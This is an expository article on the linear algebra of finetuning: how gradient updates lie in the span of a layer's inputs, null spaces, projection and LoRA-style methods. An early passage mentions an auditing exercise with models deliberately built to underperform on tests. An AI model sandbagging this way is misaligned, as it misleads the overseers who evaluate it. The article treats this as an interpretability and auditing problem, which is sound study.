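# Orthogonal projections and null spaces as an account of what finetuning changes

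## Finetuning and the linear algebra needed to describe it

Finetuning means further training an already trained (pretrained) neural network on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, developers might take a language model pretrained on a large share of the public internet and train it a little longer on a few thousand medical questions and answers. The resulting model handles medical questions differently. It may also respond differently to other inputs, and those changes are harder to find. Which of a model's responses does finetuning change, and which stay as they were after pretraining?

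Trying prompts gives only a partial answer because nobody can try them all. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) write in *Diff Mining* that it often remains unclear exactly what finetuning changed, and that subtle changes may show only in rare contexts no tester thought of. They cite an exercise in which a team of auditors received five models, two of them built to underperform on certain tests, and classified only one of the five correctly. This problem matters because the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant is itself a form of finetuning.

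Nearly all finetuning uses gradient descent, which builds its changes to a layer from the inputs that the layer received. Linear algebra can describe what these changes do and, more usefully, what they leave unchanged.

### Weight matrices and hidden inputs

A neural network is a chain of layers. Most layers have a weight matrix W, a rectangular table of numbers set by training, which turns an input vector x (a list of numbers) into an output vector y = Wx. Each entry of y is the sum of the entries of x, each multiplied by the matching entry in one row of W. The layer then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to y and passes the result to the next layer.

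In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) distinguish the raw data that enters the first layer from the "representation" of that data that enters each later layer. We will call the vector that enters a weight matrix the matrix's hidden input. For example, when a user types a sentence, a matrix halfway up the network receives a vector, often thousands of numbers long, that the earlier layers computed from the sentence.

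In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token produces its own hidden input at every layer. A prompt of 500 tokens sends 500 hidden inputs through the same matrix. Each transformer block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part with two weight matrices, which works on each token separately. The first matrix typically produces a vector with four times as many entries, and the second returns it to its original size (*Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024). According to *AGZO* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), linear layers of these kinds hold most of the trainable numbers in many architectures, so an account of what finetuning does to a single matrix applies to much of the model.

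### Gradient steps and the weight change

Training needs a loss, a single number L that measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient of L with respect to W is a table of the same shape as W, and each of its entries gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one weight rose. A gradient step moves every weight a little the other way:

W ← W − η ∂L/∂W,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

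Computing the gradient takes two passes through the network. The forward pass runs the example through the layers and produces the hidden inputs. The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's output. This gradient is the backward signal δ, which Katz and colleagues suggest thinking of as the hidden state of the backward pass. At the top of a language model, δ has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, equal to the probability the model gave that token, minus one if the token was the correct one. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.3, its entry is −0.7, and every other entry is zero or positive. A step against the gradient therefore pushes the correct token's score up and the others down.

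For one hidden input x, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product δxᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢxⱼ. Each row is x scaled by one entry of δ. With many tokens, the gradient is the sum of these matrices.

None of this is peculiar to finetuning. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, point out that the only difference between ordinary training on a task and finetuning on it is where the weights start. The weight change, ΔW, is the finetuned matrix minus the pretrained one. Other names for it are "weight diff" and, in the literature on merging models, "task vector". With W standing for the pretrained matrix, the finetuned layer computes

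(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx,

which is the old response plus a correction. The layer's response to x is still that of pretraining exactly when ΔWx = 0. For a single layer, then, the opening question becomes a question about one matrix: which vectors does ΔW send to zero?

### Directions, angles and spans

A hidden input with two entries can be drawn on paper as an arrow from the origin to the point with those coordinates. Real hidden inputs have thousands of entries, so the space that contains them, called the layer's activation space, has thousands of dimensions, but the same geometry applies. Two arrows that differ only in length have the same direction. For any matrix W, W(a + b) = Wa + Wb, and doubling an input doubles the output, so if we know what W does to two directions, we know what it does to any mixture of them.

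The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so (3, 1)·(1, 1) = 3 + 1 = 4. It is positive when the arrows point roughly the same way and negative when they point roughly opposite ways. When it is zero, the arrows are at right angles and the vectors are orthogonal. For example, (1, 1), which points up and right, is orthogonal to (1, −1), which points down and right. Each output of a layer is the dot product of one row of W with the input, so an input orthogonal to a row produces an output of zero for that row, however long the input vector is.

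The span of a set of vectors is the set of all sums of scaled copies of them. The span of (1, 1) alone is the diagonal line through the origin. Adding (1, 0) to the set makes the span the whole plane, because any point (a, b) equals b copies of (1, 1) plus a − b copies of (1, 0). Spanning a space of several thousand dimensions takes several thousand vectors, none of which is a combination of the others.

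The orthogonal complement of a span is the set of vectors orthogonal to everything in it. In the plane, the complement of the diagonal through (1, 1) is the other diagonal, through (1, −1). The complement of the whole plane is only the zero vector, since no nonzero vector in the plane is orthogonal to every other.

### Projection

Orthogonal projection sends a vector to the nearest point in a subspace (a line or plane through the origin, or a higher-dimensional equivalent). For example, the projection of (3, 1) onto the diagonal line y = x is (2, 2), the point where a perpendicular from (3, 1) meets the line. The remainder, (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1), lies on the other diagonal and is orthogonal to the first. This is the only way to write (3, 1) as the sum of a vector in the subspace and a vector orthogonal to it.

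MIT OpenCourseWare's *Projections onto subspaces* derives the matrix that does this from the one requirement that the remainder be perpendicular to the subspace. For the line through a single vector a, the matrix is aaᵀ divided by the number aᵀa. For several inputs, stack them as the rows of a matrix X. The projection onto their span is then

P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X,

the form that Shachaf and colleagues use for finetuning data. (Linear algebra courses usually put the vectors in columns, which swaps the transposes around.) The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Applied to a vector v, X takes the dot product of v with every input. The middle factor corrects those numbers for the lengths of the inputs and for their overlap with one another. Xᵀ then uses the corrected numbers as the amounts of each input to add together, so the result always lies in the span. Subtracting from the identity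 matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is, gives P⊥ = I − P, the projection onto the orthogonal complement.

For the single input (1, 1), X is one row and XXᵀ is the number 2. Its inverse is ½, and so

P = ½ × the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1),

P⊥ = ½ × the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Applying P to (3, 1) gives (2, 2), and applying P⊥ gives (1, −1), matching the drawing. Applying P again leaves (2, 2) unchanged because the point is already on the line. Every projection matrix has this property, written P² = P.

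The inverse in the formula exists only if the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. The formula therefore fails for the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2), even though they span a line that can be projected onto. It also fails whenever there are more inputs than dimensions, which is usual in a language model, where a finetuning run can send millions of tokens through a layer a few thousand numbers wide. In these cases the inverse can be replaced by the pseudoinverse X⁺, which every matrix has. HealthML's *The fundamental subspaces of a matrix* proves that P = X⁺X is the right projection whether or not the rows are independent. If the inputs span the whole space, no direction lies outside their span, so P is the identity and P⊥ is zero.

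### Null space, rank and singular vectors

The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it sends to zero. Three matrices matter here, and their null spaces should be kept distinct. The null space of X contains the vectors orthogonal to every finetuning input, and P⊥ projects onto it. The null space of ΔW contains the vectors to which the layer responds exactly as it did before finetuning. The null space of W contains the vectors that the pretrained layer maps to zero.

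The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. MathWorks' *Four fundamental subspaces of linear algebra corrected* (2016) works through a two-by-two example that amounts to the matrix with rows (−3, −9) and (4, 12). Both rows are multiples of (1, 3), so the rank is one. The matrix takes the dot product of its input with (1, 3) and multiplies (−3, 4) by the result. It therefore sends every vector perpendicular to (1, 3) to zero. These vectors form its null space, which is the line through the origin and (3, −1).

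The gradient from a single hidden input has this same form, with δ replacing (−3, 4) and x replacing (1, 3). Katz and colleagues prove that the gradient from a prompt of n tokens has rank at most n. So when the prompt is short and the weight matrix is wide, the gradient has a large null space.

Rank counts directions but doesn't measure how much the matrix stretches each one, which requires singular values and singular vectors. Any two-by-two matrix turns a circle of radius one into an ellipse, possibly a flattened one. The half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the singular values, and the axes point along the output singular vectors. The input singular vectors are orthogonal to each other and point to the places on the circle that the matrix sends to the ends of the axes. In the MathWorks example, the ellipse collapses to a line segment. The first singular value is about 15.8, with input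 direction (0.32, 0.95), and the second is zero, with input direction (0.95, −0.32). The input singular vectors whose singular value is zero, together with any input directions left over when the matrix has fewer rows than columns, span the null space.

Singular values are useful here because measurements on real networks seldom give exact zeros. Lin and colleagues found that the singular values of both gradients and hidden inputs in language-model layers fall off steeply, so a few directions carry most of the signal and the many others carry very little. Singular values also show how large a change is. In the models examined in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026), the accumulated gradients of finetuning had substantially smaller singular values than the pretrained weight matrices. By this measure, finetuning makes a small change to the weights,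 though a small change in the right direction can still alter what a model does.

### The central claim

When gradient descent finetunes a linear layer, the weight change ΔW has no effect on input directions orthogonal to every input the layer received during finetuning. Equivalently, ΔW P⊥ = 0, where P⊥ is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace of those directions.

Lin and colleagues state the corresponding fact about a single gradient in a language model's linear layers, and one gradient step on the running example illustrates it. The layer has two inputs, one output and pretrained weights (2, 0). We finetune it on the input (1, 1) with a target of 4, using half the squared error as the loss. The layer's output is 2, so δ = 2 − 4 = −2 and the gradient is (−2, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight change is (0.2, 0.2). The response to (1, 1) moves from 2 to 2.4, toward the target.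 The response to (1, −1) stays at its pretrained value of 2 rather than becoming zero. The input (3, 1) was not used in finetuning, but it is not orthogonal to (1, 1), and its response rises from 6 to 6.8. All of that 0.8 comes from (2, 2), the component that P picks out.

Such a result would appeal to people who study the internals of models because it would let them tell, from the data alone, where a model cannot have changed. They would run the finetuning examples through the network, collect the hidden inputs at a layer, and compute P⊥ to find the directions to which that layer's weights respond as before. This would guarantee, at least for one matrix at a time, that nothing has changed in those directions, which testing cannot do because it can find changes but never show that none remain.

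This requires the finetuning data. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that finetuning datasets are often unpublished or too large to work with directly, and that weight changes are not generally interpretable on their own. Someone who has both sets of weights but not the data can still subtract one from the other to get ΔW and compute its null space, but this doesn't show which texts produce the directions in it.

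Whether an input is orthogonal to the finetuning inputs depends on the vectors that reach a matrix, not on the subject of the text. Two texts that seem unrelated to a reader can produce vectors that overlap a great deal. Kocher and colleagues compared the token scores of finetuned models with those of their base models on ordinary web text, and could often recover the subject of the finetuning from the differences, even when the text had nothing to do with it. For example, a model finetuned on documents about baking cakes may give the token "cake" a higher score than its base model does in passages where no one is baking.

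## The exact result for one linear layer

A single gradient step on one input did not change the layer's response to a direction orthogonal to that input. The same holds after any number of steps on any number of inputs, provided the direction is orthogonal to all of them. The proof uses only the form of the gradient.

### Adding up the gradient steps

The weight Wᵢⱼ affects only the output entry yᵢ, to which it contributes Wᵢⱼxⱼ. If Wᵢⱼ rises by a tiny amount ε, yᵢ rises by εxⱼ. The loss then rises by εδᵢxⱼ, because δᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with yᵢ. The gradient entry for that weight is therefore δᵢxⱼ, so the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product δxᵀ, and each of its rows is a multiple of the input.

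The loss function affects only δ. With half the squared error, δ is the layer's output minus the label. Saha and colleagues note that δ changes but the formula still holds with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, or with nonlinear functions elsewhere in the network. They also extend the formula to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. There, the patches of the image under the filter replace x.

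The gradient of a batch is the sum of these outer products over all its examples and tokens, and each step subtracts that sum times the learning rate. If we number the inputs t = 1, 2, …, T in the order in which the layer receives them, the whole weight change is

ΔW = −Σₜ ηₜδₜxₜᵀ.

An example that passes through the layer ten times contributes ten terms. A run of 1,000 steps, each with 8 prompts of 500 tokens, produces a sum of 4 million terms. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) gives this sum for any differentiable loss and for a linear layer anywhere in a deep network.

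To see what finetuning did to the response to some input q, multiply ΔW by q:

ΔWq = −Σₜ ηₜ(xₜ·q)δₜ.

Each finetuning input changes the response to q in proportion to its dot product with q. If q is orthogonal to every xₜ, all the dot products are zero and ΔWq = 0. Since P⊥ turns any vector into one orthogonal to every xₜ, ΔW P⊥ = 0, which is the central claim. Equivalently, every row of ΔW lies in the span of the inputs.

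Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace this mathematics to 1964 work by Aizerman and colleagues on the perceptron, an early one-layer classifier. They point out that a layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a memory that stores the starting weights and every training input together with its backward signal. The output for a new input is the starting weights' output plus a sum of the backward signals, each weighted by the dot product of its stored input with the new one. If the new input is orthogonal to all the stored ones, this sum is zero and the output comes only from the starting weights.

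The result depends on this comparison being a dot product. Schlegel and colleagues build layers that use other comparisons, such as one whose value shrinks as two inputs get farther apart but never reaches zero. In such a layer, every training example has some effect on the response to every input, so no direction is guaranteed to stay unchanged.

The converse is false. ΔW can send q to zero even if q overlaps with the finetuning inputs, because the terms in the sum may cancel. An input that the model already handles perfectly also has δ = 0 and adds nothing to ΔW. P⊥ therefore projects onto the directions that must keep their old responses whatever happens in training. Other directions may also keep theirs, depending on the training.

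### A new input is not an unseen direction

Consider a layer with one output and pretrained weights (2, 1). We finetune it on the input (1, 1) with the label 5, using half the squared error as the loss. The output starts at 3, so δ = −2 and the gradient is (−2, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (2.2, 1.2) and the output to 3.4. Each later step closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the output and the label. Every step is a multiple of (1, 1), so the two weights rise by the same amount and converge to (3, 2).

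The response to (1, −1) is 1 both before finetuning (2 − 1) and after it (3 − 2). We call (1, −1) an unseen direction, meaning an input direction orthogonal to every input the layer received in finetuning.

The input (1, 0) was not in the finetuning data either, but the response to it rises from 2 to 3 because it has a component along the finetuning input. That component is (½, ½), and the response to it rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The remaining component, (½, −½), is orthogonal to the finetuning input, so the response to it stays at 0.5.

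So an input can be new to the layer without being orthogonal to the finetuning inputs. The result guarantees the old response only for the part of a new input that P⊥ keeps. Someone who checks that a prompt is absent from the finetuning data therefore learns very little about whether finetuning changed the model's response to it. They would need to know the dot products between the prompt's hidden inputs and those of the finetuning data, which are seldom exactly zero.

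### What the labels and the backward signals determine

Suppose the label in the example had been −7 instead of 5. The weights would have moved to (−3, −4), which is further and in the opposite direction, but still parallel to (1, 1). The response to (1, −1) would still be 1. Labels affect δ, which sets how much of each input finetuning adds to the weights, but they don't affect the subspace that the inputs span.

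In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) derive an equation that makes the separation explicit. If a layer with one output starts with zero weights, its trained weights must be a combination of the inputs, w = Xᵀα, where α is a list of coefficients. If the layer also fits every label exactly, XXᵀα equals the list of labels. XXᵀ contains only the dot products between inputs, so the labels appear only on the other side of the equation, and they determine α.

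An experiment in the same paper shows how much the coefficients matter. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, with one layer of 512 hidden units, on 50,000 colour photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, it classified 50.5% of new photographs correctly. When they gave the same photographs random labels, the network still learned 99.3% of them, but its accuracy on new photographs was 10.6%, about the same as guessing. The pixels were the same in both cases, so the weight changes in the first layer had to lie in the same span.

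That span also left very few dimensions outside it. Each photograph entered the network as 2,352 numbers, and 50,000 photographs can easily span a space of that size. At least one direction remained outside the span. The researchers had subtracted each photograph's own average from its entries, so the entries of every input added up to zero, and every input was orthogonal to a uniformly grey image. Training therefore could not change what the first layer's weight matrix does to uniform grey, but this had no practical value because the same subtraction removes uniform grey from every new photograph too.

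Zhang and colleagues made the remark about the span while arguing about why networks with more weights than training examples still work on new data. Saha and colleagues cite it to argue that if updates always lie in the span of the current inputs, then restricting updates to directions orthogonal to an earlier task's inputs should leave that task's responses unchanged. They built a training method on this idea.

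ΔW has a mirror property, which concerns outputs. Each column of δxᵀ is a multiple of δ, so every column of ΔW lies in the span of the backward signals. If an output direction u is orthogonal to every δₜ, finetuning cannot move the layer's output along u for any input whatsoever. The last matrix of a language model gives a simple case. With cross-entropy, the entries of δ there add up to zero, since they are the token probabilities minus 1 for the correct token. Gradient steps on that matrix can raise some token scores and lower others, but they cannot change the total. (This assumes that the model does not use the same matrix to encode its input tokens, as some models do.)

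Katz and colleagues use both descriptions to explain how a gradient step stores a fact in the two matrices of a transformer block. In one example, they edit a model to answer "Paris" to the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for". The gradient of the first matrix consists of copies of the hidden inputs it received during the prompt, and when they translate these into vocabulary, they find the token "team". Adding or subtracting such copies changes how strongly the block's internal units respond to similar inputs later. The gradient of the second matrix consists of copies of the backward signals, which push the block's output toward the representation of "Paris".

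If the inputs to a layer are fixed, we can compute their span before training. But the backward signals depend on the labels and on the model's current errors, so in general we have to run the training to find their span.

### The conditions behind the result

The derivation assumes that the inputs are fixed, training starts from the pretrained weights, and the updates are plain gradient steps, with no weight decay and no bias. In practice, finetuning often breaks at least one of these conditions, and the consequences depend on which one.

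If only one layer trains, each example gives it the same hidden input at every step, so we can compute P from a single pass of the data through the pretrained network. If earlier layers also train, the hidden inputs change from step to step. ΔW still lies in the span of all the hidden inputs the layer received during training, but that span can be larger than the one we computed. In the two-dimensional example, suppose one training example produced the hidden input (1, 1) at the first step and (1, 0) at a later one. These vectors span the whole plane, so no direction is guaranteed to keep its old response. If we had collected hidden inputs only from the pretrained network, we would wrongly conclude that the response to (1, −1) could not change.

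The starting weights matter because gradient descent never changes them in directions orthogonal to all the training inputs. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains that the weights always equal the starting weights plus a linear combination of the training inputs. If we train the example layer from (0, 0) instead of (2, 1), it ends at (2.5, 2.5). It gives the correct answer, 5, for the input (1, 1), but its response to (1, −1) is 0 instead of the pretrained 1. Pretrained responses are lost in the same way whenever developers replace a layer with fresh weights before finetuning, as they often do with the final layer of a classifier.

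The result also holds for some variations on plain gradient steps. The learning rate may vary, and each step may use a random batch of examples, since every term is still a multiple of some input. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, also stays within the span. The result fails for methods that rescale the gradient of each weight separately. For example, suppose the finetuning input is (2, 1) and an optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient entry, moving every weight by the same amount. The weights then move along (1, 1), which is not a multiple of (2, 1), so the response to the orthogonal direction (1, −2) changes. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, similarly rescales the gradient of each weight separately.

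Gunasekar and colleagues work out what replaces the span for some other methods. Exponentiated gradient descent multiplies the weights at each step instead of adding to them, and the logarithms of the weights move within the span of the inputs. For natural gradient descent, they train on the single input (1, 2) with the label 1 and find that the step size affects which solution the method reaches, which it would not with plain gradient descent.

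Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, including the part that P⊥ picks out. In the example, it would shrink the response to (1, −1) from 1 toward 0.

Many layers add a bias, a trainable vector b, to their output, so that y = Wx + b. A bias acts like the weight on an extra input that is always 1. The finetuning input (1, 1) becomes (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1) becomes (1, −1, 1), so their dot product is 1 instead of 0. If the example layer has a bias that starts at zero, finetuning ends with weights of about (2.67, 1.67) and a bias of 0.67, and the response to (1, −1) rises from 1 to 1.67. The identity ΔW P⊥ = 0 still holds for the weight matrix, but every output shifts by the change in the bias. Freezing the biases prevents this shift, as does leaving them out, which Saha and colleagues did in their networks.

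### Where finetuning ends

The result so far describes only what finetuning does not change, but for a model that is a single linear layer, a theorem gives the finetuned weights in full. Shachaf and colleagues state it as Theorem 4.1 and credit it to earlier work, including work by Gunasekar and colleagues.

The model has one output, so its weights form a vector. Write θ_S for the pretrained weights (S for source) and θ_T for the weights that would give the correct label for every possible input of the new task (T for target). Finetuning uses n examples in d dimensions, with n smaller than d. Shachaf and colleagues assume that the n inputs are linearly independent, that pretraining learned θ_S perfectly, and that finetuning continues until the loss on its examples is zero. The finetuned weights are then

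w = P⊥θ_S + P∥θ_T,

where P∥ is another name for P. Within the span, the model has learned the new task perfectly. In every unseen direction, it still has its pretrained weights.

The proof treats P⊥w and P∥w separately. Every gradient step lies in the span of the inputs, and P⊥ sends that span to zero, so P⊥w keeps its starting value, P⊥θ_S. At zero loss, w gives the correct label on every finetuning input, so Xw = Xθ_T. The difference w − θ_T is therefore orthogonal to every input, so P∥ sends it to zero and P∥w = P∥θ_T. Adding the two parts gives the formula, w = P∥θ_T + P⊥θ_S. This proof does not need the inputs to be linearly independent, as long as we compute P∥ with the pseudoinverse.

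In the example, many other weights would also have fitted the label. Any pair that adds up to 5 gives the correct answer for (1, 1), including (2, 3) and (4, 1). Gradient descent chose (3, 2), which is the closest of them all to the pretrained weights (2, 1). This is true in general. Let v be any other weights that fit the finetuning labels. Since v and w agree on every input, v − w is orthogonal to the span, while w − θ_S lies in it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

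‖v − θ_S‖² = ‖v − w‖² + ‖w − θ_S‖²,

so v is further from θ_S than w is. Nobody asked gradient descent to stay close to the pretrained weights. It does so because it has no means of moving in the other directions.

Gunasekar and colleagues prove this for every loss that reaches its minimum at a single finite prediction, such as squared error. Cross-entropy has no such minimum when each example has one correct answer, because the model can always lower the loss by becoming more confident. If a linear classifier can separate its training examples, its weights therefore grow for as long as training continues. The formula for P∥w fails in that case, and also when finetuning stops before the loss reaches zero, but in both cases P⊥w still equals P⊥θ_S at every step.

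### The error on new inputs

Leaving a response unchanged is good if we wanted to keep it and bad if the new task required a different one. The second half of Theorem 4.1 measures the cost in the second situation. The finetuned model differs from the correct one by θ_T − w = P⊥(θ_T − θ_S), and its average squared error on new inputs of the task is

R = ‖Σ^½P⊥(θ_T − θ_S)‖².

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the task's inputs, which are assumed to average zero. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the difference between what the task requires and what pretraining taught. P⊥ removes the part of that difference that finetuning has corrected, and Σ^½ weights what remains by how much new inputs vary in each direction.

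Suppose the correct weights for the example task are (4, 1), which give 5 for the input (1, 1). The difference from the pretrained weights is (2, 0), and P⊥ reduces it to (1, −1). If new inputs vary equally in all directions, with variance 1, the average squared error is 2. If they stay close to the diagonal through (1, 1), with a variance of only 0.01 in the direction of (1, −1), the error is 0.02. The finetuned weights are equally wrong in both cases, but in the second case few inputs produce a large error.

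More examples leave fewer unseen directions. Shachaf and colleagues show that when inputs vary equally in every direction, the error is at most about (d − n)/d times the squared distance between θ_S and θ_T. With n = 100 examples in d = 1,000 dimensions, this limit is still 90% of what it was before finetuning.

Inputs that vary more in some directions than in others make the picture more interesting, because a random sample of them covers the strong directions first. Shachaf and colleagues derive a bound that separates the m strongest directions from the rest and holds with high probability:

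R ≤ 2g³‖P_strong(θ_T − θ_S)‖²/λₘ² + 2g‖P_weak(θ_T − θ_S)‖².

P_strong and P_weak project onto the strong and weak directions, λₘ is the variance in the weakest of the strong directions, and g shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. The term for the strong directions falls like 1/n^1.5, while the term for the weak directions falls only like 1/n^0.5.

They checked this prediction in a simulation with 1,000 dimensions, where the inputs had a variance of 1.5 in 50 directions and 0.3 in the other 950. The source and target weights differed only in the high-variance directions in one setting and only in the low-variance directions in the other, with the same total distance between them in both. With very few examples, the model did worse when the difference lay in the high-variance directions, as expected, since new inputs vary five times as much there. But this error fell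 sharply with more examples and reached zero well before there were 1,000. So the distance between two tasks' weights is a poor guide to how well finetuning will work, even in a model this simple.

The researchers also used real data, from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They pretrained a linear model to tell one pair of digits apart, such as 2 and 3, then finetuned it on another pair, such as 5 and 6, using between 10 and 30 examples. Over many such pairs of tasks, they measured how well three quantities predicted the error on new images. The table gives the R² values, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

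| Predictor of the error | 10 examples | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between source and target weights | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| An earlier bound, adapted to finetuning | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Bound of Shachaf and colleagues, with m = 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Their bound was the best predictor throughout, though its lead nearly disappeared at 30 examples. This is good evidence that the directions in which two tasks differ matter, as well as the distance between them. It is weaker evidence for the theorem itself, because the table concerns the bound rather than the exact error formula, and whether a handwritten digit is a 5 or a 6 isn't exactly a linear function of its pixels.

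The theorem also covers only models that consist of a single linear layer. Adding layers, even linear ones, can change the size of the part of the response that P⊥ preserves. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives exact error formulas for one simple family of multilayer linear models.

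## What makes an input direction unseen

The guarantee ΔW P⊥ = 0 does not constrain ΔW if the finetuning inputs span the whole space, as they usually do in a language model. LLaMA-2-7B, for example, passes vectors of 4,096 entries between its layers. About ten pages of text contain that many tokens, and their hidden inputs will span the whole space unless some are exact linear combinations of others. A finetuning set of 100,000 examples can contain tens of millions of tokens.

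Lin and colleagues found that hidden inputs vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others. A direction in which they hardly vary is nearly orthogonal to all of them, so we expect finetuning to change the weights only slightly along it. We can calculate the size of this change for one linear layer with squared error.

### How much finetuning learns in each direction

Let w be the weights of a layer with one output, and let w* be the weights that fit the n finetuning examples best. The gradient of the average loss is C(w − w*), where C = XᵀX/n. Each step therefore multiplies the gap w − w* by I − ηC.

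C has a set of orthogonal eigenvectors, which are directions that it stretches without turning. It multiplies each eigenvector v by a number λ, equal to the average of (x·v)² over the finetuning inputs. If the inputs average zero, λ is their variance along v. As *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) points out, gradient descent treats these directions independently. Each step multiplies the gap along v by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps the share of the original gap that finetuning has closed is

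1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ.

*Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for training that starts from zero. In finetuning, the initial gap is the distance between the pretrained weights and w*. The table shows the share of this gap that training closes with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Variance λ | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
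| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the direction in the last row is exactly unseen. The direction in the row above is nearly unseen after 100 steps, but 10,000 steps close most of the gap there too. So whether a direction counts as nearly unseen depends on the length of training as well as the data.

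*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) studies the limit of very small steps, where the share becomes 1 − exp(−ηtλ). It compares this with ridge regression, which penalises the size of the weights with strength μ and learns a share λ/(λ + μ) in each direction. The two behave similarly when μ = 1/(ηt). In the example, μ is 0.1 after 100 steps, and ridge regression learns 91% where λ = 1 and 1% where λ = 0.001. In finetuning, stopping early therefore has much the same effect as penalising distance from the pretrained weights.

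The finetuning data determine how far the weights move along a direction, but the change in output also depends on the inputs the model receives afterwards. Closing a small share of the gap can therefore still change the output a lot. Suppose the gap along a direction with λ = 0.001 is 2, and finetuning closes 1% of it, moving the weights by 0.02. A typical finetuning input has a component of about 0.03 in that direction, so its output changes by 0.0006. An input from another task might have a component of 50 there, and its output would change by 1.

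The formula requires squared error, but a weaker bound holds for any loss if the hidden inputs stay fixed and every step uses all the data. Summing the gradient steps, as in the exact proof, shows that the response to a unit vector v changes by at most ηt√λ times the root-mean-square size of the backward signals. Because the bound scales with √λ, reducing the variance λ to a hundredth reduces the bound only to a tenth.

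### Where to put the cut-off

Using the graded version as a test requires choosing a variance below which a direction counts as unseen. The directions below that threshold form the approximate null space of the inputs. The natural unit for the threshold is 1/(ηt). Finetuning closes about 63% of the gap along a direction with that variance, and about 1% along a direction with a hundredth of it. The mathematics doesn't determine whether 1% is small enough for a direction to count as unseen.

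Other rules have their own problems. A fixed threshold depends on the scale of the inputs, since doubling every input quadruples every variance. We could instead keep the strongest directions until they account for, say, 97% of the total variance, and call the rest unseen. Suppose the variances in four directions are 100, 1, 1 and 1. The first direction alone accounts for 97% of the total, so this rule would call the other three unseen. Yet with a learning rate of 0.01, 100 steps would close 63% of the gap in each of them. (AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts in language models, uses a fixed threshold, and the choice affects how much room it has for edits.)

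A simpler rule is to fix the number of directions in advance. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *LoRA-Null* to find directions that carry little of a model's existing knowledge. They run 256 samples from NQ Open, a set of factual questions, through the model. Each sample has up to 1,024 tokens, so a layer a few thousand numbers wide could receive up to 262,144 hidden inputs. They then take the r directions in which these inputs are weakest, where r is the rank of the adapter they plan to train. They call this an "operational relaxation" of the null space because it always returns r directions, whether or not the inputs are negligible in them.

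### Spaces that are easy to confuse

LoRA-Null uses the null space of inputs that represent old knowledge, whereas the exact result concerns the null space of the finetuning inputs. Other methods use the pretrained weights and need no inputs.

| Space | What we need to compute it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Null space of the finetuning inputs | Finetuning data and the model | Ordinary gradient descent cannot change the layer's response here |
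| Null space of old-knowledge inputs | Data representing what the model should retain | Changes here do not affect the layer's response to those data |
| Null space of the pretrained W | The weights | The pretrained layer outputs zero here |
| Small singular directions of W | The weights | The pretrained layer responds weakly here |

A layer with two inputs and one output shows why the differences matter. Suppose its pretrained weights are (1, −1) and the old data consist of the input (1, 1). The response to that input is zero, so (1, 1) lies in the null space of W. But the direction is not free to use, because adding (0.5, 0.5) to the weights would raise the response to the old input from 0 to 1. Adding (0.5, −0.5) would leave it at 0, even though the pretrained layer responds strongly to (1, −1). Zero can be a response that the layer has learned, as when a unit that detects French text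 outputs zero on English text.

The weights contain some information about the old inputs. Training from small random weights with weight decay leaves little weight in directions that the inputs never use, so these directions tend to have small singular values. But a small singular value does not mean that the inputs never used a direction, because a layer can also learn to ignore a direction that its inputs use all the time.

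*Null-LoRA* is a different method from LoRA-Null, despite the similar name. It confines its updates to the null space of the pretrained model itself.

### LoRA-Null and MiLoRA

LoRA restricts the weight change to a product BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. A computes the dot product of the hidden input with each of its rows, and B turns those r numbers into a change in the output. Ordinary LoRA initializes A randomly and B at zero. To reduce forgetting, researchers can initialize A differently, and two methods that do this are based on opposite assumptions about which null space matters.

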